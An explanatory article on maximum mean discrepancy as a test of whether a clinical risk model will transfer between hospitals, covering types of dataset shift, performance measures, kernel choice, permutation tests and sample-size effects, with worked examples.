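# Maximum mean discrepancy as a test of whether a model will transfer between sites and regions

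## What changes when a model is moved to a new site?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions, estimated from a sample of each. Machine-learning researchers use it to check whether the data a model will meet in a new place differ from its training data. Much of the evidence on this use comes from medicine, where models often move between hospitals that admit different patients, treat them differently and record their care in different systems. Before such a move, a hospital wants to know how well the model will predict there, and it is not obvious that the hospital can learn this from a distance between two sets of patients.

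Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model, trained at other hospitals, that uses data from the first day of an intensive-care stay to estimate the chance that the patient will die in hospital. Here the "source" is the site whose data trained the model, and the "target" is the site that will receive it. The target has plenty of inputs, such as ages, blood pressures and laboratory results, but few outcomes against which to check the predictions, partly because deaths are rare. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) studied records from 179 hospitals in the United States. Mortality ran from 3.9% to 9.3% across the middle half of those hospitals, so a thousand stays at one of them would yield between 39 and 93 deaths. Hospitals with little money are probably in the worst position. Paige Nong, a public-health researcher at the University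 of Minnesota, has found that they tend to buy their models off the shelf, and she warns that these models may not suit local patients.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome, P for the distribution at the source and Q for the distribution at the target. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of patients. P(Y | X), which the model estimates, is the risk of death for a patient with given inputs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* and most other work call any difference between the joint distributions P(X, Y) and Q(X, Y) a dataset shift. The effect on the model depends on which factor, P(X) or P(Y | X), has changed.

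Under **covariate shift**, the mix of patients differs between sites, Q(X) ≠ P(X), but patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both, Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) identifies hospitals with different patient mixes in eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays in the United States. Hospital 443 tends to have younger patients and more African American patients than the database as a whole, hospital 283 has older patients, and hospital 208 is close to the average. These demographic differences concern only Q(X), so they cannot establish whether a 70-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk in all three hospitals. Even if the risk is the same, covariate shift can change a model's performance, because the model is an imperfect estimate of P(Y | X) and the target site may have more of the patients for whom that estimate is poor.

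Under **conditional shift**, which many authors call concept shift, the risk differs for patients with the same inputs: Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names two causes: different standards of care between centres and unrecorded prognostic factors. The same kind of shift can also happen over time at a single site. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a commercial model that raised alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising spurious alerts.

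**Label shift** is defined by splitting the joint distribution the other way, into P(Y) P(X | Y). The frequency of the outcome differs, Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease, but the following January the model flags 5% of patients. More patients now have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

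Label shift changes P(Y | X), since a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak. It multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor. If mortality is 3.9% at the source and 9.3% at the target, the factor is about 2.5, and a patient with a 20% risk at the source would have a 39% risk at the target. The usual correction is to add a constant to the model's log-odds. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, point out that this requires a good estimate of the outcome's frequency at the target, which is hard to get in practice.

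Moving a model to a new site usually involves more than one kind of shift. Wan and colleagues use a diagnostic model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) as an example of changed disease frequency. The model came from secondary care and did worse in primary care, where it had both lower sensitivity (the share of patients with a clot whom it correctly identified) and lower specificity (the share of patients without a clot whom it correctly cleared). Label shift alone cannot explain this. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift the model's outputs for patients with a given outcome have the same distribution at both sites, so sensitivity and specificity would not change. The patients with clots, or those without, must also have looked different in primary care.

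Papers use the names for these shifts inconsistently. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y | X), which most authors would call concept shift. Wan and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any difference in P(X), whether or not P(Y | X) also changes. Their reason is practical. In their research on sleep apnoea, they selected people from the general population who matched a sleep clinic's patients on every measured characteristic. Prediction still did not work equally well in the two groups, because the data did not include everything that leads a doctor to refer someone to such a clinic.

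### Why inputs alone are not enough

A hospital that has inputs but no outcomes can estimate Q(X) and compare it with P(X), but it has no sample from Q(Y | X). An invented example illustrates how much this leaves unknown. At the source, 20% of patients have low blood pressure. Of these patients, 20% die, compared with 2% of all others. The model has learned these two risks exactly. At the target, 25% of patients have low blood pressure.

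| | Low blood pressure | Risk if low | Risk if normal | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |
| Target, if covariate shift | 25% | 20% | 2% | 6.5% |
| Target, if label shift | 25% | 42% | 5.6% | 14.8% |
| Target, if better care halves the risk at low pressure | 25% | 10% | 2% | 4.0% |

The model's predictions are exactly right in the first target row, less than half the true risk in the next, and twice the true risk for patients with low blood pressure in the last. The inputs are identical in all three rows, so any quantity computed from the inputs alone, including MMD, has the same value in each.

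Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that in general, even with perfect knowledge of P(X, Y) and Q(X), it is impossible to calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the target unless an assumption about the shift uniquely determines Q(Y | X). Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that every kind of patient at the target also occurs at the source. The hospital can then reweight the source patients by Q(X)/P(X) and calculate the error. Label shift is another, with weights Q(Y)/P(Y). Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the two methods, applied to the same data, give different errors for every classifier, and collecting more inputs does not help the hospital choose between them.

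Conversely, P(Y | X) can change while P(X) stays the same. This is worse for anyone who relies on inputs, because comparing them would not reveal the change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

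According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), checking for label shift requires outcomes from both the original site and the new one, but fewer than checking for conditional shift, because it compares only how often outcomes occur, not how they relate to the inputs.

### Measures of performance

*Accuracy*, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. In the invented example, a classifier that predicts death only when the risk exceeds 50% never predicts death, yet it is right 94.4% of the time at the source.

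Medical studies therefore tend to report the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which some papers write AUROC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

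The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model can have a good AUC even if its probabilities are badly wrong. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is calibrated, 40% of the patients it gives a probability of 0.4 have the outcome. The *calibration slope*, which summarises part of this agreement, is the slope from a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients). Singh and colleagues treat this as a sign of overfitting, which is a model's reliance on peculiarities of its training data.

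The AUC and the calibration slope can both stay the same even when a model's predictions become wrong at a new site. Under pure label shift, a perfectly calibrated model keeps the same AUC because the ranking of patients does not change, and its slope stays at 1 because every log-odds is off by the same constant. Yet patients with a true risk of 39% could receive a prediction of 20%. The AUC is also a poor guide to the burden of false alarms. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a mortality model for neurological intensive care that reached a respectable AUC of 0.801 on eICU patients, but 69.7% of the patients it flagged there survived to discharge.

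The *generalisation gap* is a model's performance at the target minus its performance on held-out source data, meaning source patients not used in training. A negative gap in AUC means the model performs worse at the target.

### The vocabulary of testing

Two samples of patients never match exactly, even when both come from the same hospital. A statistical test compares the difference between the samples with the differences that chance alone would produce. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that both samples come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05, which produces a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons where the distributions are the same.

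*Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ. It rises with the number of patients and the size of the difference, so the test may fail to reject at a hospital merely because it has few patients. When the samples consist of inputs, the null hypothesis is Q(X) = P(X), which does not involve the model or its errors.

### How much performance changes in intensive care

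The best overview of how models like the one in the vendor's offer perform at new sites is a systematic review by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*. They looked for studies up to December 2023 that used machine learning to warn of deterioration in intensive-care patients from routine records. Of the 572 studies they found, only 84 (14.7%) tested the model on patients from a geographically separate hospital, and 82 of those 84 reported an AUC.

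On average, the AUC was 0.037 lower at the new hospitals (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), a smaller drop than the reviewers had expected. But individual changes varied more than chance could explain, from −0.391, enough to make an excellent model useless, to +0.140. The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. A separate review, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in external cohorts.

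The average loss may be too high or too low. For each study, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the algorithm that had done best on the source data. The top result is usually due partly to luck, so some of the loss would probably have appeared even at an identical hospital. But researchers who test a model elsewhere may have built it to transfer, in which case the untested majority would do worse. The evidence is also narrow, because almost 80% of the externally tested studies used some version of MIMIC, a public database from a single American hospital. The AUC can also understate the harm. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the models' AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a score that rewarded timely warnings they did worse there than making no predictions at all.

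Rises in AUC deserve as much attention as losses. The model is the same at both hospitals, so Rockenschaub and colleagues take a marked rise as a sign that the hospitals have a different case mix. If the target admits many patients who are plainly well and many who are plainly dying, ranking them is easy and the AUC goes up. Ranking is harder when nearly all the patients are moderately ill, so the AUC can fall without any fault in the model. To distinguish a hard set of patients from a failed transfer, the reviewers recommend that researchers also train a model on the target's own data and report its performance as a rough ceiling.

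This creates a difficulty for any distance between inputs, because a distance is never negative, so its sign cannot indicate whether the AUC will rise or fall. The patients at the hospital where the AUC rose by 0.140 may well have differed from the source patients as much as those at the hospital where it fell by 0.391. In the review, 50.5% of moves either lowered the AUC by no more than 0.05 or raised it, so a test that flagged every hospital whose patients differed from the source could flag many of these moves. To be useful to the hospital with the vendor's offer, a measure has to take different values for harmful moves than for harmless or favourable ones.

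## How does maximum mean discrepancy measure the difference between two sites?

The simplest way to compare the patients of two hospitals is to compare averages, such as mean age or mean blood pressure, but averages can miss large differences. One hospital might treat mostly people in their sixties and another a mixture of 35-year-olds and 95-year-olds, with the same mean age at both. Comparing the mean of age squared as well would reveal that difference, because the two means together determine the variance. But two distributions with the same mean and variance can still have different shapes.

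Each of these comparisons takes a function f of the inputs, averages it at both sites and subtracts. If two distributions differ, some bounded continuous function has a different average under each. However, searching all such functions for the largest difference doesn't work with samples. Unless the same values turn up in both samples, some continuous function equals 1 at every sampled source patient and −1 at every sampled target patient. Its averages would differ by 2 even if both samples came from one hospital. The set of functions must therefore be rich enough to reveal real differences, but restricted enough for estimates to converge as the samples grow. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) proposed such a set, and most of the theory below comes from the longer *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012).

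### The functions that a kernel allows

The set starts from a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two patients are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two patients' inputs and σ is the *bandwidth*. Identical patients score 1, patients one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and patients three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

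With one patient fixed and the other free to vary, the kernel is a smooth bump centred on the fixed patient. Weighted sums of such bumps, f(t) = a₁k(x₁, t) + a₂k(x₂, t) + …, together with the limits of such sums, make up the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of the kernel. Functions in this space have lengths and angles, as arrows do. The squared length ‖f‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j. The *unit ball* contains every function of length 1 or less, and MMD is the largest difference in averages that any of them achieves:

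MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of [E f(X) − E f(Z)]

Here X is a random source patient and Z a random target patient. (Most papers write Y for the target patient, but Y already stands for the outcome.)

The limit on length keeps the functions smooth. With the Gaussian kernel, the value of a function in the unit ball can differ by at most 0.10 between two patients a tenth of a bandwidth apart, but by up to 1.32 between patients two bandwidths apart. The function therefore cannot jump from 1 to −1 between near neighbours, as the unrestricted functions did to separate any two samples.

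Nobody has to search through the unit ball, because the maximum has a formula. The word "reproducing" refers to the fact that f(x) equals the inner product of f with the bump centred on x. Averaging over source patients, E f(X) is the inner product of f with the average bump, μ_P(t) = E k(X, t), which Gretton and colleagues call the *mean embedding* of P. The difference in averages is then the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. Among functions of length 1, the one that points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q makes this largest, and the maximum is the length ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Squaring it and multiplying out gives

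MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Z, Z′) − 2 E k(X, Z)

where X′ is a second, independent source patient and Z′ a second target patient. In words, MMD² is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between them.

### An example by hand

To estimate MMD² from m source patients x₁, …, x_m and n target patients z₁, …, z_n, replace each expectation with an average over pairs:

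MMD²ᵤ = 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ)

The first two sums don't compare any patient with themselves. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that over many repeated samples it averages to the true MMD².

Suppose that each hospital has two patients and one input, with values 0 and 1 at the source and 1 and 2 at the target, and that the bandwidth is 1. The two source patients are one unit apart, so their similarity is e^(−1/2) = 0.607, and so is that of the two target patients. The four source–target pairs are (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 2), with similarities 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607, which average 0.587. Hence

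MMD²ᵤ = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.587 ≈ 0.039

This number means very little on its own. If both hospitals had patients with values 0 and 1, the same formula would give −0.39. An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself can't, because the estimate's errors must average to zero.

Some studies use a *biased* estimate that keeps the self-comparisons. This estimate is never negative, and for the first pair of samples it gives a squared distance of 0.43, eleven times the unbiased value. However, it is above zero on average even between identical hospitals, and by more when the samples are small. For one normally distributed input with variance 1 and a bandwidth of 1, the average squared distance between two identical hospitals would be about 0.017 with 50 patients each and about 0.0008 with 1,000 each. A study that ranks hospitals by the biased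 estimate can therefore place the small ones furthest from the source just because they are small.

### Where the two sites differ

The function that achieves the maximum is the *witness function*. Up to a scaling constant it is

f*(t) = E k(X, t) − E k(Z, t)

which is the average similarity of t to source patients minus its average similarity to target patients. It is positive around values that are more common at the source and negative around values that are more common at the target. In the example by hand it is 0.43 at 0, zero at 1, which both hospitals share, and −0.43 at 2.

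Gretton and colleagues illustrate the witness function with a normal and a Laplace distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so comparing means and variances cannot separate them. The witness function, computed from 20,000 samples, is negative where the Laplace distribution is denser, at its sharper peak and in its heavier tails, and positive in between.

Nobody can plot this function when it has dozens of inputs, but a hospital can compute its value for each patient. The patients with the most negative values are of a kind that was relatively rare at the source, and a clinician can read their records.

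### Characteristic kernels

If P = Q, then MMD is zero for any kernel. The converse depends on the kernel. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, yields only functions that are quadratic in the inputs, so MMD is zero whenever the means, variances and correlations agree, and the normal and Laplace distributions above would count as identical. A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′ is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform, which splits it into waves of different frequencies, leaves out no range of frequencies.

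This guarantee is limited in practice because it concerns the true distributions, and a hospital has only samples. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions on the kernel, clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero. The distributions they construct differ at high frequencies, meaning in fine detail, which the limit on length suppresses. Suppose nurses at one hospital round blood pressure to the nearest 10 while those at another record it to the nearest unit. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 20, this difference would barely affect the MMD, and a sample of ordinary size would not reveal it. The difference would be harmless for most models, but it might affect one that relied on exact readings.

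### The same difference at several bandwidths

Take one input with a standard normal distribution at the source, N(0, 1), and the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation at the target, N(1, 1). With a Gaussian kernel the expectations have an exact solution:

MMD² = 2σ/√(σ² + 2) × [1 − exp(−1 / (2(σ² + 2)))]

| Bandwidth σ | Similarity within a site | Similarity between sites | MMD² |
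|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.0097 |

MMD² is 18 times larger at bandwidth 1 than at bandwidth 10, although the hospitals are the same in every row. It tends to zero when the bandwidth is very small, because almost no two patients count as similar, even within a hospital, and also when the bandwidth is very large, because nearly all patients count as similar to each other.

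This particular shift stands out somewhat more clearly at bandwidth 10, where MMD² is 0.0097, than at bandwidth 1, where it is 0.177. With 50 patients from each of two identical hospitals, chance gives the unbiased estimate a standard deviation of about 0.0006 at bandwidth 10 and about 0.015 at bandwidth 1. The true values are 17 and 11 times those figures. The larger bandwidth does better here because it makes MMD little more than a comparison of means. The square root of 0.0097 is 0.098, almost exactly the difference in means divided by the bandwidth. That suits a pure shift in the mean, but a difference in spread or shape would barely affect MMD at such a large bandwidth.

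Most studies set the bandwidth with the *median heuristic*, which uses the median distance between all pairs of patients in the pooled samples. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, could not establish where the rule came from, and the textbook that authors usually cite for it does not contain it. Some authors use the median distance itself, while others divide it by √2. For the two normal distributions above, with samples of equal size, these versions give bandwidths of about 1.07 and 0.76 and MMD² values of 0.177 and 0.167, so the choice makes little difference here.

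The heuristic works well for some differences and badly for others. Garreau and colleagues compared it with the bandwidth that maximises a criterion for the test's power. The two bandwidths were almost the same when the distributions' means differed greatly, but the heuristic's bandwidth was too large when the variances differed. The researchers suspect that this happens in many tasks where the distributions are not well separated, which is probably the usual situation for two hospitals, whose patient populations overlap heavily.

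Other studies avoid using a single bandwidth. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) sums several Gaussian kernels of different widths, basing the bandwidth on the mean squared distance between pairs. Its MMD² is the sum of the values for the separate kernels, so it tends to grow with the number of kernels. Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, stresses how much the bandwidth affects the estimate and also covers adaptive estimators.

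### Units and irrelevant variables

The Gaussian kernel depends only on distance divided by bandwidth. If a laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value is 88 times larger, so MMD at a fixed bandwidth changes even though the patients are the same. The median heuristic cancels a change of units that scales all inputs equally. It doesn't correct for inputs on different scales, because distance is calculated from the sum of squared differences across all inputs. According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), the squared bandwidth under this heuristic is roughly twice the sum of the variances, so the inputs with the largest variances dominate it.

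Suppose a hospital compares two independent, normally distributed inputs: platelet count, with a standard deviation of 100, and creatinine, with a standard deviation of 1. Platelet count has the same distribution at both sites, but mean creatinine is one standard deviation higher at the target. With the bandwidth from that rule, about 141, MMD² is 0.000035. If the hospital first *standardises* the inputs, dividing each by its standard deviation, the rule gives a bandwidth of 2 and MMD² is 0.107, about 3,000 times larger.

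Even after standardising, MMD² depends on how many other inputs are included. If the hospital adds another 48 standardised inputs that are independent of the rest and have the same distribution at both sites, MMD² falls from 0.107 to 0.006. The difference in creatinine has not changed, but it is now a small part of the distance between any two patients. This calculation assumes that the bandwidth grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) shows is true of the median heuristic. MMD also gives creatinine the same weight whether the model relies on it heavily or ignores it.

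For these reasons, raw MMD values from two studies cannot be compared if the studies used different kernels, scaling or inputs, and no particular value is large or small in itself. Some papers also report MMD and others MMD², so the same result could appear as 0.42 or 0.177. Within a single study, values for different hospitals are comparable if the researchers fix the inputs, scaling and kernel in advance and use the unbiased estimate. Recalculating the median for each pair of hospitals gives each pair its own kernel, so the values are no longer comparable.

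### Categories and missing values

Hospital records contain categories, such as sex or type of admission, as well as measurements. For categories, a natural kernel equals 1 if two patients belong to the same one and 0 otherwise. Gretton and colleagues show that MMD² is then the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference in frequency between the two sites. In the invented example of the previous section, 20% of source patients and 25% of target patients had low blood pressure. The frequencies of low and not-low blood pressure each differ by 0.05, and MMD² = 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

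Inputs of different types can be combined by giving each its own kernel and then adding or multiplying the kernels. Adding them makes MMD² the sum of the values for the separate inputs, which is easy to interpret but misses differences in how the inputs occur together. Two hospitals could have the same distributions of ages and diagnoses, yet one might see heart failure mainly in the old and the other mainly in the young, and the sum would be zero. Multiplying the kernels detects this difference because two patients then count as similar only if they are similar on every input, but irrelevant inputs again dilute the result.

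A common shortcut is to code categories as 0 and 1, standardise them like any other input and apply one Gaussian kernel to everything. This gives rare conditions a lot of weight. If 1% of patients have a condition, standardising puts them ten standard deviations from everyone else on that input.

A missing value has no distance to any other value, so researchers must decide how to handle it before calculating MMD, and their choice affects the result. Suppose doctors measure lactate in 80% of patients at the source and 40% at the target. If the researchers fill the gaps with the average, 20% of source patients and 60% of target patients will have the same value, and MMD will show a difference even if true lactate levels have the same distribution at both sites. This may be what the hospital wants, because the model will receive the filled-in values too. If the researchers drop patients without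 a measurement, they compare only patients whose doctors thought the test was worth ordering. They could also treat "measured or not" as a separate categorical variable. Its MMD² would be 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, or 64 times the value for low blood pressure, and the hospital would know that the difference was in how doctors order tests.

### Wasserstein distance, energy distance and classifiers

Replacing the unit ball with a different set of functions gives a different distance. The **Wasserstein distance**, or earth mover's distance, uses all functions whose slope never exceeds 1. It equals the smallest average distance that patients' values must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is easier to interpret than MMD because it is in the units of the input. Between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), for example, it is exactly 1. It also needs no bandwidth, although with several inputs it still depends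 on how they are scaled. Its main weakness, as Sriperumbudur and colleagues note, is that its estimates converge slowly when there are many inputs, whereas the rate for MMD does not depend on their number. This advantage of MMD is smaller than it appears, because the true MMD can shrink as inputs are added, as it did in the creatinine example.

The **energy distance** is 2E‖X − Z‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Z − Z′‖. It has the same form as MMD², with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) sets out the general correspondence, and *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) covers both with one formula. The energy distance is a form of MMD without a bandwidth, but it grows with the scale of the data. For the two normal distributions it is 0.54, and it would be 5.4 if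 every value were ten times larger.

A hospital can also train a **classifier** to predict which site a patient came from. If it does no better than chance on new patients, it has found no difference between the sites. Gretton and colleagues note that any classification method can be used to measure similarity this way, including neural networks and decision trees. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), with equally many patients from each, the best possible classifier is right 69% of the time. Accuracy means the same thing in every study, whatever the units. A classifier can learn to ignore the 48 irrelevant inputs, and some tree-based methods accept categories and missing values directly. However, it needs enough patients for both training and testing, and a poor result may reflect a poor classifier. An equally likely problem with hospital records is that a classifier identifies the site almost perfectly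 from a difference that has no bearing on who dies, such as how a laboratory rounds its results.

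## How does the number become a statistical test, and what does a rejection mean?

In the example worked by hand, comparing two patients from each hospital gave an MMD² of 0.039. To judge whether that is large, a hospital needs to know what values chance produces when both samples come from the same distribution. Those values depend on the distribution, the kernel and the number of patients, so no standard table lists them.

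### The permutation test

The usual solution is to generate the chance values from the data themselves, by shuffling the site labels:

1. Calculate MMD² between the source and target patients.
2. Pool all the patients and ignore where they came from.
3. Divide the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate MMD² between them.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 199.
5. Rank the original value among all 200. The p-value is the share of the 200 values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

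At the 5% level, the test rejects if the original value is among the ten largest. In the example by hand, the pooled values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and there are six ways to assign them to the two hospitals. Four pair the 0 with a 1 and give 0.039, the original value. The other two pair the 0 with the 2 and give −0.078. The p-value is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. With two patients per hospital, the p-value cannot fall below 1/3, because swapping the two groups does not change MMD².

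The test controls false alarms because of a property called *exchangeability*. If both hospitals draw their patients independently from one distribution, every assignment of labels to patients is equally likely. The original value is then one of 200 values produced in the same way, so it has a 10 in 200 chance of being among the top ten. *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) proves that the false alarm rate is exactly the chosen level for any sample size and any distribution, if the test breaks ties at random in a suitable way.

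Exchangeability also restricts how researchers prepare the data. They can safely use the median distance in the pooled sample as the bandwidth because it does not depend on the hospital labels. If they instead use the labels to find the bandwidth that makes the two hospitals look most different, they have to repeat the search after every reshuffle or run it on separate data.

Some researchers instead set the threshold using a mathematical bound that holds for every distribution. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe such bounds as overly conservative, meaning that the test misses many real differences. Others fit a standard curve, such as a gamma distribution, to the chance values, which is fast but gives no guarantee about the false alarm rate.

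### Repeated stays, clustered patients and neighbouring map cells

Hospital records often violate exchangeability. Some patients have several stays, and the stays of one patient resemble each other. In the real data, each patient's stays are all at the same hospital, which raises the average similarity within sites. Reshuffling individual stays splits them between hospitals, so the original MMD² looks unusually large even if the hospitals draw their patients from the same distribution.

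Repeated records from the same patient can make the test reject much too often. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every patient appears twice with identical values. With one normally distributed input and a bandwidth of 1, a test at the 5% level that reshuffles records individually would reject in a little over 20% of comparisons between identical hospitals. Collecting more patients would not lower that rate. Reshuffling patients instead of stays corrects the problem because it keeps each patient's records together.

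The same problem arises when a study compares two regions with several hospitals in each. Patients at one hospital share its referral patterns, laboratory and record system, so the researchers should reshuffle whole hospitals. With three hospitals in each region there are only 20 arrangements, and because swapping the regions doesn't change MMD², the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. So a test at the 5% level could never reject, however many patients each hospital had. With four hospitals in each region there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.03.

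Maps raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model predicts crop yields from satellite images, and researchers compare the map cells of two regions. Neighbouring cells have similar soil and weather, so a thousand cells contain much less information than a thousand independent observations. Reshuffling single cells would scatter each "region" across the whole map, and almost any two real regions would look different by comparison. Reshuffling blocks of adjacent cells reduces the problem if the blocks are large enough to be nearly independent of each other.

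### What sample size does

Even with independent patients, the result depends heavily on how many there are. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) gives a formula for the variance of the unbiased estimate when the distributions are the same and the samples are large. For one standard normal input, a bandwidth of 1 and n patients at each site, the standard deviation is about 0.77/n, and the 5% threshold is about twice that.

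Now suppose the target's mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher than the source's. If the input is age, with a standard deviation of 17 years, the difference is 1.7 years. The true MMD² is about 0.0019 regardless of sample size.

| Patients per site | Standard deviation due to chance | True MMD² in those standard deviations | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0077 | 0.25 | about 9% |
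| 1,631 | 0.00047 | 4 | about 70% |
| 5,000 | 0.00015 | 12.5 | over 99% |

The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row. With 100 patients per site the test will almost certainly miss it, and with 5,000 it will almost certainly reject. Yet few clinicians would expect a model to fail because its patients were two years older. When samples are small, the test can also miss differences that might matter. With 50 patients per site, it would detect a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, or about five years of age, only about one time in four.

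The smaller sample limits how much the test can detect, so a vendor's large training set cannot make up for a hospital's lack of data. The formula implies that comparing m patients with n others is about as informative as comparing two samples of size 2mn/(m + n). A hospital that compares 50 patients with a source of 100,000 does no better than if both sites had 100.

The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, but no two hospitals have identical patient distributions. With a characteristic kernel and enough data, the test will therefore reject the null for any pair of hospitals. A rejection means that the samples were large enough to reveal a difference, which may be trivial. The p-value does not measure the size of the difference, so a study should also report the estimated MMD² and its uncertainty. Evidence that two sites are similar requires an equivalence test, whose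 null hypothesis is that the sites differ by at least a chosen margin.

### Many pairs of sites

Studies often compare every hospital with every other. Ten hospitals make 45 pairs, and if all ten had the same distribution, tests at the 5% level would still reject for about two pairs on average. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the level by the number of tests. Each of the 45 tests then rejects only if its p-value is below 0.0011, which keeps the chance of one or more false rejections to at most 5%.

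The correction raises the number of reshuffles needed. With 199 reshuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005, so no pair could reach the corrected threshold. The researchers would need at least 899. The 179 hospitals in the study by Singh and colleagues would form 15,931 pairs, and each pair would need over 300,000 reshuffles. Comparing each candidate target only with the source of the model it is considering would be more sensible. The correction also reduces power, and trivial differences in large samples would remain significant because their p-values are far below any corrected threshold.

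### Choosing the kernel for power

A poor choice of bandwidth can make a large difference undetectable in practice. In *B-tests*, Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko (2013) constructed two distributions, each with 25 clusters of points in a five-by-five grid. The clusters are round in one distribution and elongated in the other. With a bandwidth of 1, roughly the width of a cluster, the standard test needed about 190 samples to bring the rates of false alarms and missed differences down to 5% each. With the bandwidth set by the median heuristic, it either needed more than 60,000 samples or took too long to run.

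The heuristic fails here because most pairs of points are in different clusters, so the median distance reflects the size of the grid. At that bandwidth, the shape of a single cluster hardly affects the similarities. Hospital patients also form clusters, such as those admitted after heart surgery and those with an overdose. If two hospitals have the same mix of these groups but differ within them, a test that uses the median heuristic could miss the difference.

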